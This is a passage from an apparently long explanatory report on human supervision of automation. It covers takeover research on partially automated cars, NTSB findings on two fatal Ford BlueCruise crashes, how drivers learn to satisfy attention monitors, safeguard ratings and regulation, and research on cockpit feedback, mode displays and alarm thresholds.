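A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly but not steering is on the loop. A Level 3 driver watching a film is out of the loop, which the system is designed to allow. Someone steering by hand while lost in thought is also out of the loop. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum, because a car may do most of the steering while the driver still feels its forces through the wheel.

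Monitoring here means understanding how the situation will develop, including what the automation will do. By that standard, a driver who watched the rubbish bag and waited for the car to avoid it was at best partly on the loop. The definition helps explain the crashes, but it is hard to apply while someone is driving, because eye movements can show where drivers are looking but not whether they expect to act themselves or expect the car to act.

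Merat and colleagues also left open whether a driver can safely go straight from out of the loop to in the loop. Some drivers may need to watch for a while first, as plant operators did when they came in early to get a feel for the process. A warning of a few seconds gives them little time to do so.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. A simulated crash can't hurt anyone, so participants may feel less pressure to act quickly. But they may also react faster than they would on an ordinary commute, because they know the experimenters are likely to stage something. Zhang and colleagues thought simulators could still show which conditions make people slower, even if the measured times don't apply on real roads.

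Repeated takeovers also make experiments less representative of ordinary driving. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describe simulator work in Delft in which each participant took over nine times with seven seconds' warning. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after an automated drive began. Repeating the takeovers lets researchers compare how the same person performs in different traffic conditions and with different distracting tasks, but it also gives participants much more recent practice than someone whose car has driven without trouble for months. In the meta-analysis, a single earlier takeover made drivers a second faster.

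Small samples also reveal little about rare failures. If all 30 drivers in an experiment take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 takeovers without a failure, ideally each by a different driver who was not expecting to take over.

A test track is more realistic, but even there the Volvo drivers had two staff members in the back seat, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Much of the research also starts timing at a takeover request, but many real takeovers happen without one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that Level 2 drivers often intervene on their own initiative. For these cases, it measures the time from the driver's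 first action to the system's disengagement.

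## Can a car keep its driver watching the road?

A Level 2 driver may get no signal when something goes wrong, so most cars with partial automation have a driver monitoring system, which estimates whether the driver is attentive and warns them if not. These systems change what drivers do, but they measure the position of a driver's hands, head or eyes, and a driver can avoid the warnings without paying much attention to the road. The clearest examples come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

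### How driver monitoring works

The simplest way to monitor the driver is with a sensor that measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel may not produce enough torque to register, while a nudge from a knee may. In an earlier Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, the NTSB found that the car's Autopilot system had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds. Some cars instead have capacitive sensors, which respond to touch.

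A camera pointed at the driver's face gives more direct information. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell, but it cannot detect what the driver is thinking about.

The system then needs a rule for when to act. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, BlueCruise had a hands-free mode for mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze in both modes, and only the windscreen counted as looking at the road. If the driver looked elsewhere, the alerts built up in stages:

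1. After five seconds, a visual warning appeared among the instruments. A chime came with it unless the driver was already looking at the instruments.
2. If the first warning was only visual, the chime followed three seconds later.
3. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and an alert the driver could feel.
4. Finally, the car braked to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane lines.

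Some other systems also have a lockout, which stops the driver from switching the automation back on for a time or for the rest of the trip.

The five seconds had to be continuous. If the camera detected the driver looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally went back to zero.

### San Antonio: a driver who kept glancing up

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

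An attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. But the Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before, when the Honda was about 880 feet (270 metres) away. Each alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds.

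The car also recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Alert timer at the end of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | At least 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but his short glances at the road kept resetting the timer, so the car gave no further alert. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

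People easily miss rare hazards in such short glances. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people could spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of road video when half the clips contained one. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, people who saw the road briefly missed 57 percent of the hazards. Baggage screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and a driver on a nearly empty highway at night has equally little reason to expect a stopped car.

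The car's braking systems did not help either. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it ignored vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. Otherwise, it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake hard in traffic. Automatic emergency braking could act at higher speeds, but only if the radar and camera data together gave high confidence that there was something to hit. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

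The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and judged that he understood how BlueCruise worked. That judgment may be too generous to Ford, because the owner's manual told drivers to keep watching the road but did not mention that the cruise control would ignore a stopped vehicle above 65 mph. A driver could know he had to supervise the car without knowing one of its most important limitations. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level roughly four times Texas's legal limit, which may explain why his car was stopped there.

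### Philadelphia: a driver who seemed to be looking ahead

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota Prius. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who had stopped to help and was getting out, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

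The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated its driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a Pennsylvania standard of 0.08. Cannabis may have added to the alcohol's effect. At her speed, the Elantra could have been in view for about five seconds, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. A car just ahead of her that swerved round the Elantra may have blocked her view for part of that time.

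BlueCruise did nothing to prevent the speeding. A feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit was evidently off, and even with it on, she could have set the car to travel 20 mph above the limit. Work zones alone did not restrict hands-free mode.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that partial automation leads people to stop paying attention, because the driver was drunk and speeding and could have crashed the same way in a car with no automation. But it does show another gap in the monitoring. For the last five seconds before impact, the system recorded that the driver was looking at the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. A picture taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

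Investigators tested whether the system would mistake looking at a phone there for looking at the road. They adjusted a stationary Mach-E to match the camera picture and asked a man to look at a phone in the same position, first sideways and then upright. Both times, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone in the way, it correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see an object between the driver's eyes and the road.

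The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she was using one. Investigators could not examine her phone, and her records show no call or text at the moment of the crash. The test also involved only one person, who was three inches taller than she was. Ford had designed the system to detect only distraction, so even if it had recognised the phone, it could not have recognised that a driver with open eyes and a raised head was drunk.

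### What drivers learn from the alerts

People get to know a monitoring system as they use it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation while they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The study was a joint project of MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that also rates cars.

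At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked for attention only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. Its first alert was a flashing light and a message on the central screen, with no sound. If the driver didn't respond, the car added tones, usually after about 15 seconds. If there was still no response, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

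The drivers set off 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage. In about half of the alerts that investigators could classify, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough. Drivers usually ended the alert by nudging the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
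|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but they also set off more alerts. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

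The alert drew drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, 56 percent during it, and 74 percent afterwards. The figure fell during the alert because many drivers looked at the screen where it appeared. The system had taught drivers to respond by checking the screen and moving the wheel.

Sixteen alerts escalated to a lockout. Nine happened in the first week and one in the fourth, so the lockouts may have discouraged long lapses. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, and three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, which suggests they missed the message or didn't understand it.

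The alerts seem to have replaced some long periods of inattention with shorter, more frequent ones. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the alerts reduced distraction overall, because they had no drivers without alerts for comparison and coded behaviour only around the alerts, not over whole trips. Shorter lapses are probably safer, since crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. However, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The last five seconds in San Antonio were an example of this.

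IIHS and MIT also studied 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for about a month. The car's Pilot Assist system required hands on the wheel. Drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted, whether they used the system rarely or often.

Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had improved attention reminders, did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30 percent of the time while using the system. They had also been recruited for driving a lot on highways, so the comparison cannot show what the new reminders achieved. It also cannot fully separate the effect of Pilot Assist from drivers' choices about when to use it, since someone may switch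 it on in order to eat a sandwich.

### How good are the safeguards?

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None earned the top rating of good. The tests set requirements in five areas:

- **Monitoring:** The system must respond if the driver looks down, if something covers the driver's face or the camera, or if the driver's hands are not available to steer. For hands-free systems, testers also hold a foam block the size of a phone.
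- **Attention reminders:** Two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, must begin within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds the car must add a third kind or start to slow down.
- **Emergency procedure:** The car must begin to slow within 35 seconds, send for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the trip.
- **Driver involvement:** The driver must start or confirm every lane change, and small steering corrections must not switch off lane centring.
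- **Other safety features:** The system must not work if the driver is unbelted or has turned off automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

No system met all the monitoring requirements, and only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements. Seven systems gave no combined alert in the first 15 seconds. But at least one system performed well in each area, which suggests that manufacturers already knew how to fix many of the weaknesses.

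Lexus Teammate was the only system rated acceptable. When a tester looked away and held a foam block in both hands, it began audible and visual alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16.

Ford's results show that a system can pass a test and still fail on the road. BlueCruise met every requirement for attention reminders, although the Mach-E rated poor overall. The reminder test used a driver who looked away continuously, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing up. Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS also reported that Ford's systems did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

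### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Safeguard ratings assess a car's design, not its crash record. IIHS concluded in 2024 that there was "little evidence" from crash data of any safety benefit from partial automation. Mueller and colleagues do, however, list automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning among technologies that prevent certain crashes. Many cars have these features as well as partial automation, so a fair comparison has to measure what the automation adds.

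Manufacturers' figures rarely isolate the effect of driver assistance on crashes. Tesla, for example, has for years published how many miles its cars travel per crash with driver assistance on, and compared the result with a much lower US average. The assistance may explain little of the difference, because drivers use these systems mainly on limited-access highways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any kind of road.

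Suppose a car crashes once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not the assistance is on. If 90 percent of assisted miles and 30 percent of manual miles are on highways, it crashes once every 3.1 million assisted miles and once every 1.3 million manual miles. Assisted driving looks more than twice as safe as manual driving, even though the assistance has no effect on crashes in this example.

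Differences in the cars' ages and in who owns them can also distort the comparison. A company may count only crashes that set off an airbag, while the national figure includes smaller collisions. Drivers may also switch off the assistance when traffic or weather gets difficult, so the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. A useful study would compare similar cars on the same roads, with and without partial automation, and count crashes the same way for both.

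The official US data are not good enough for that either. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but a crash may never enter the database if no one tells the manufacturer about it. Ford had submitted 35 reports by the end of 2025. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

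The data also don't include how many miles people drove with these systems on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report that mileage, and by 2026 the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the response. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether Ford's 35 reports represent a high crash rate or a low one. The count also can't be fairly compared with that of a company that detects crashes more reliably.

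### What rules and consumer tests require

European rules go further than American ones. The EU has required systems that track a driver's gaze and warn of distraction in new car models since 2024, and extended this to all new cars in July 2026. The warnings must work during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP, a European consumer testing programme, has stricter criteria, which a car must meet to earn top safety ratings. The NTSB compared them with the system on the two Fords:

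| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The Euro NCAP rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver would have received both alerts at least two seconds earlier, but none of his recorded glances in the last five seconds was long enough to trigger another. The rule on repeated glances could have produced a further warning, unless he looked at the road for two full seconds between the first and second alerts, which would have restarted the count. The car kept no detailed record of that period, so it is unknown whether he did.

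UN Regulation 171 governs approval of driver assistance systems of this kind in Europe. It leaves the driver responsible and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under it in April 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers cannot check how the RDW assessed the driver monitoring.

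The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected that a single national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU (ETSC, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, 2026). But Germany's transport minister supported rapid approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026).

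In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to change the system's speed limits. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the software could previously exceed the limit by up to half. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the change lowers the maximum from 150 km/h to 110. The lower speed gives the driver more time to notice a mistake, however good the monitoring is. As of 1 December, EU member states had not voted on wider approval. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date and Tesla Assisted Driving as the system's current name.

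When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for designing Level 2 systems. NHTSA was still doing research. The NTSB, which can recommend rules but not make them, asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert the driver soon enough to keep eyes-off-road time short. A new US standard for automatic emergency braking covers approaching a stopped vehicle at highway speed in the dark. It should provide a better backup when the driver fails to react, but it does not require the car to keep the driver attentive.

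### US investigations of Tesla

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that NHTSA was reviewing 58 cases in which cars had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The cases included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. Even an attentive driver may have very little time to stop a car that enters a junction on red.

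Investigators also have to establish who was in control. In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a Tesla Model 3 that had hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that an automated driving assistance system was in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). But a driver can override a system that is still on. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes one such case.

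Two other deaths involved the opposite problem, cars that stopped when they should have kept moving. In October 2025, Model 3s stopped in live highway lanes in Florida and Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Popa reports that driver assistance was on in both cars, but that Tesla removed the description of events from the public versions of its crash reports. A car that slows down because its driver is unresponsive can stop in traffic, but it has not been publicly established that this happened here.

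In September 2026, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 drivers apparently asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos are good reason to test whether the monitoring reliably detects sleep, but they cannot show how often it fails because they leave out drivers whom an alert woke in time.

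## What must the machine show its operator?

Driver monitoring can get a person to look up, but what they learn depends on what the machine shows them. An operator needs to know what the machine is doing, why, what it will do next, how close it is to its limits and whether it is still working. Researchers have tested displays for several of these needs, mostly in simulators and with small groups.

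### The case for better feedback

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot corrected more and more until it reached its limit. The crew had no time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. They regained control, but the aircraft was badly damaged.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this case to argue that the problem was poor feedback, not the "overautomation" that critics blamed. The autopilot had flown well for as long as it could, but it gave the crew almost no indication of how much it was compensating. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control could similarly "camouflage" faults in process plants.

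Norman asked readers to imagine one captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. Neither captain is controlling the aircraft, but a first officer who had to keep increasing the correction would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for a cause.

In a fuel leak reported in 1987, the crew discovered by chance what the autopilot had not announced. The flight engineer noticed that the level in one tank was falling although all three engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and only then saw that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. The aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel earlier. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the incident, the flight engineer again failed to notice the wheel's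 position, even though he had read the report.

Designers leave out such feedback because the automation works without it, and the job looks finished once the device does what the customer asked. Norman also admitted that better feedback was hard to build. A programmer could easily write a warning for an unusual wheel position or a falling fuel level, but nobody in 1989 knew how to write one for an unforeseen problem. Existing attempts gave operators either too little information or repeated, unwanted comments.

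In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named observability and directability as the two basic requirements for automation. For observability, they wanted displays not only to give current values but also to highlight events, project future behaviour and form patterns that an operator can take in at a glance. On the 747, a thrust gauge gave a current value. An event display would have marked when the failing engine's thrust began to differ from that of the other three. A projection would have shown how soon the autopilot would be unable to correct any further. Four thrust bars side by side would have formed a pattern, with one bar shorter than the rest.

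### What is it doing, and why?

The mode display on an airliner usually names methods of control, such as "pitch" for holding speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots have to work out for themselves what the aircraft is trying to achieve. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, the combination PITCH and IDLE could stand for more than three different behaviours. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, replaced these terms with the name of the behaviour:

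| What the aircraft is doing | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Flying faster to get back down to its ideal path, after starting down late | 355, PITCH, IDLE | 355, LATE DESCENT |
| Holding its speed on a path that is too steep, until the path levels out | 340, PITCH, IDLE | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED |

The difference matters to a pilot because an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to miss its next altitude restriction. The existing display distinguishes the two only by target speed.

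Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulator from Portland to Seattle in three groups. One group had the new display and a computer tutorial of up to two hours, another had the tutorial and the existing display, and the last had neither the tutorial nor the new display. The experimenters stopped the flight eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after the next event. These were the percentages of correct answers:

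| | New display and tutorial | Tutorial only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation, all questions | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Current behaviour | 83 | 70 | 60 |
| Next situation, all questions | 83 | 77 | 79 |
| Next altitude target | 96 | 79 | 64 |
| Next mode display | 91 | 86 | 79 |

Experience does not explain these results, because the pilots with the new display had flown the MD-11 for only 604 hours on average, against 1,022 and 1,672 in the other groups. But predicting the next mode display may have been easier for them, because they had to choose one behaviour while the others had to choose two control modes. The experiment also measured what pilots understood when someone stopped the flight and asked, not whether they would have looked at the display unprompted.

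Naming a machine's behaviour tells the operator what it is doing more clearly than why. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which working automation did something unexpected. Of the 89 pilots asked why an aircraft had flown through the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, 83 percent gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam in much the same way. Another question asked why an aircraft had missed its altitude restrictions on a correctly programmed descent, and only 21 percent of the 89 answers were as good. The flight computer does not show pilots the calculations involved in that descent. Pilots with more flying hours did no better.

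Mauro and colleagues wanted training to cover what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. A display could show some of this information, such as whether a target speed came from the crew or the flight computer. The survey by Mauro and colleagues is evidence that pilots lack this knowledge, but not that displaying it would help.

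### What will it do next?

Pilots in Sarter and Woods's 737-300 survey complained that they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated. Most navigation displays show the route from above, which is little help with a descent. In *Impact of vertical situation information on vertical mode awareness* (1995), Vakil, Hansman and Midkiff examined incident reports and mode displays and concluded that pilots most needed better feedback on vertical flight. They drew up requirements for a vertical situation display, which shows the flight path from the side.

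A drawn path can also mislead. If the crew has programmed a descent but selected a mode that ignores it, a line drawn from the program shows a path the aircraft won't follow. The projection has to be based on the active mode and its targets, and include any armed mode that is about to take over.

The evidence that displays help operators predict what the machine will do next is weaker than the evidence that they help operators understand what it is doing now. In the MD-11 experiment, the new display helped pilots most with predicting the next altitude, but their overall score on the next situation was only four points above that of pilots with neither the display nor the tutorial. A behaviour label helps a pilot expect certain events, since descent normally follows cruise, but it doesn't show when they will happen.

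### Getting a mode change noticed

A clearer label helps only if the pilot looks at it, and pilots often miss changes on the mode display. One remedy is to signal the change through a sense that is less busy than sight. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tried this in *Good vibrations*, a 1999 simulator experiment with 21 flight instructors. When the automation changed mode by itself, a third of them got only the usual visual signals, a third got only a vibration on the wrist from a device like a small pager, and the rest got both.

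*Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (Ohio State University, 2000) reports that the pilots with visual signals alone noticed 83 percent of the changes, while both other groups noticed nearly all of them. The vibration cut response time from about five seconds to about two for one type of event, and saved about a second for most others. It did not interfere with the visual tasks the pilots were doing.

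A vibration can also indicate what kind of change the machine has made. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the device buzzed on the inside or outside of the wrist for two different kinds of mode change, and pilots confused them in only seven of 168 cases. In a separate experiment, coloured cues at the edge of vision also improved detection, and pilots almost never mistook one for another, though they still missed a considerable number. A follow-up found that such cues are harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

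Pilots sometimes failed to feel the vibration while using that arm to move a control, and shaking in the aircraft might mask it. The instructors knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task, so the 83 percent probably overstates how often pilots notice visual signals in ordinary flying. The experiment could not show whether a pilot would still respond to the vibration after a year of harmless mode changes.

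### How close is it to its limits?

Adaptive cruise control can brake only moderately, and its "on" light looks the same whether it has plenty of braking in reserve or almost none. Suppose a system can slow a car at no more than 3 m/s². To avoid hitting a slower vehicle that keeps a steady speed, the car needs a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is the difference in speed and *d* is the gap. If the car is closing at 10 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, it needs 2 m/s², which the system can manage. If the gap is 12.5 metres, it needs 4 m/s², and the driver has to brake.

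In 2007 Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display that shows this margin. A shape on the screen changes with the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed and the time to collision, and fixed marks show the limits of the cruise control. In a driving simulator, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently when traffic exceeded those limits, and none of them crashed then. In heavy traffic, they also tended to switch the system off before it reached its limits. Seppelt and Lee concluded that keeping drivers informed may work better than warning them when the system fails.

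A car can also display a confidence level for its own driving. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 people in a simulator. Those who saw the display took control faster when needed, although they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less. That combination is good for a Level 3 driver, but looking at the road less is a serious drawback for a Level 2 driver.

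A confidence display is useful only for trouble the car can detect. In the Volvo test-track study, the car did not respond to the object in its lane. A car that fails to recognise a hazard may keep displaying high confidence while driving at it. Drivers who had learned to rely on the display would then be worse off than those who had learned to distrust the car.

The same idea would suit the autopilot in the fuel leak. Norman suggested that it signal the crew when it was compensating more than usual, or more than when they first engaged it. This would take little computing, because the autopilot already has a figure for how much it is compensating. But someone must decide how much compensation is unusual, and all alarms share this difficulty.

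### Is it still working?

When a machine gives no warning, either nothing is wrong or the warning system has failed. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still in a stall, because the computers had rejected the speed data.

Norman also describes a case without automation, in which a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. It crashed because the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack, and the first officer did not realise it. The first officer had told him the approach was too low and got no answer. But this captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered and often flew low. United Airlines had earlier used simulators to test how crews cope when a captain quietly stops functioning during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and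 four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Silence is informative only if a partner who is functioning normally almost always replies. Suppose a captain answers 95 percent of calls, each independently of the last. Two calls in a row would then go unanswered by chance only once in 400 pairs, so the first officer should suspect a problem. If the captain answers only 10 percent of calls, both calls would go unanswered in 81 percent of pairs, and the silence would mean almost nothing.

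A machine can show that it is running by giving a regular sign, such as a counter that advances with each completed check. The sign has to depend on the function the operator cares about. A clock that keeps ticking after the sensors have failed would be worse than a blank screen, because the operator could take it to mean that the sensors still work.

Bainbridge thought that detecting rare events quickly might require "alarms on alarms". She also passed on a suggestion that plants wire their most important readings directly to the panel and use the computer for detail. Otherwise, operators used to computer-generated displays may lose those displays in the emergency that calls for manual control. She reported no test of either suggestion.

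### Why most alarms are false

An alarm spares the operator from watching for a rare event, but when the event is rare enough, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 intervals. The detector catches 99 percent of failures and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal intervals. In a million intervals:

- there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 99 of them;
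- there are 999,900 normal intervals, and the detector gives a false alarm in 9,999 of them;
- the operator hears 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1 in 100.

If each interval lasts a minute, the operator hears a false alarm about every 100 minutes and faces a real failure about once a week. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, applies this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false or unnecessary even if the sensors are excellent.

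The designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold of evidence the detector needs to sound an alarm, but it will then miss more failures. The table shows the same detector at different thresholds, assuming that its readings follow normal distributions. The last column shows how many failures the operator would respond to if the share of alarms he or she answered equalled the share that were real.

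| False alarms per million intervals | Failures caught, of 100 | Share of alarms that are real | Failures the operator responds to, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 99 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 9% | 8 |
| 100 | 82 | 45% | 37 |
| 10 | 65 | 87% | 56 |

If we consider only the detector, moving from the first row to the second removes about 9,000 false alarms but misses five more failures. That is worthwhile if one missed failure does less harm than about 1,800 false alarms. In an aircraft or a reactor, a missed failure may well do more harm, which is one reason designers of safety systems tend to set thresholds low.

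The last column can reverse that judgment. It is based on probability matching, the tendency to answer unreliable alarms about as often as they turn out to be genuine. James Bliss and colleagues found this tendency in most participants in a 1995 experiment. If operators behave this way, the most sensitive of the four settings in the table is the worst. But they may not, because an operator who can check an alarm against a gauge in two seconds can tell whether it is genuine and has little reason to ignore it.

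*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the loss of trust as the cry-wolf effect. It cites a 1985 analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, which showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. A driver can also lose trust in a warning that was technically correct. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time, but also leaves more time for the other car to move out of the way. If it does, the driver experiences the warning as unnecessary.

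Operators who get an alarm may still not know whether to act. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) had air traffic controllers and pilots talk through incidents in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft had lost radio contact as rush-hour traffic approached. Controllers would have been overwhelmed if they took control of every incoming aircraft, but redirecting only the first few might have pushed those aircraft towards the others. The group could not agree on a response and eventually left the problem to the pilots.

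Dekker and Woods concluded that an alarm with a single threshold comes either too early to justify action or too late to leave much choice. They wanted the machine to show that it was having increasing difficulty, and why, so that the supervisor could look into the problem before having to solve it. They did not test this proposal, so their study supports it less well than it supports their criticism of single-threshold alarms.

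A simpler improvement is to grade the alarm. A likelihood alarm might indicate that a failure is possible, probable or certain, in effect using several thresholds at once. Sarter reports that under high workload, people are better able to decide whether to interrupt what they are doing with these alarms than with ordinary on-off ones. "Possible" alarms will still be false most of the time, but the operator will not have to treat them like "certain" ones.

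### Can a machine show too much?

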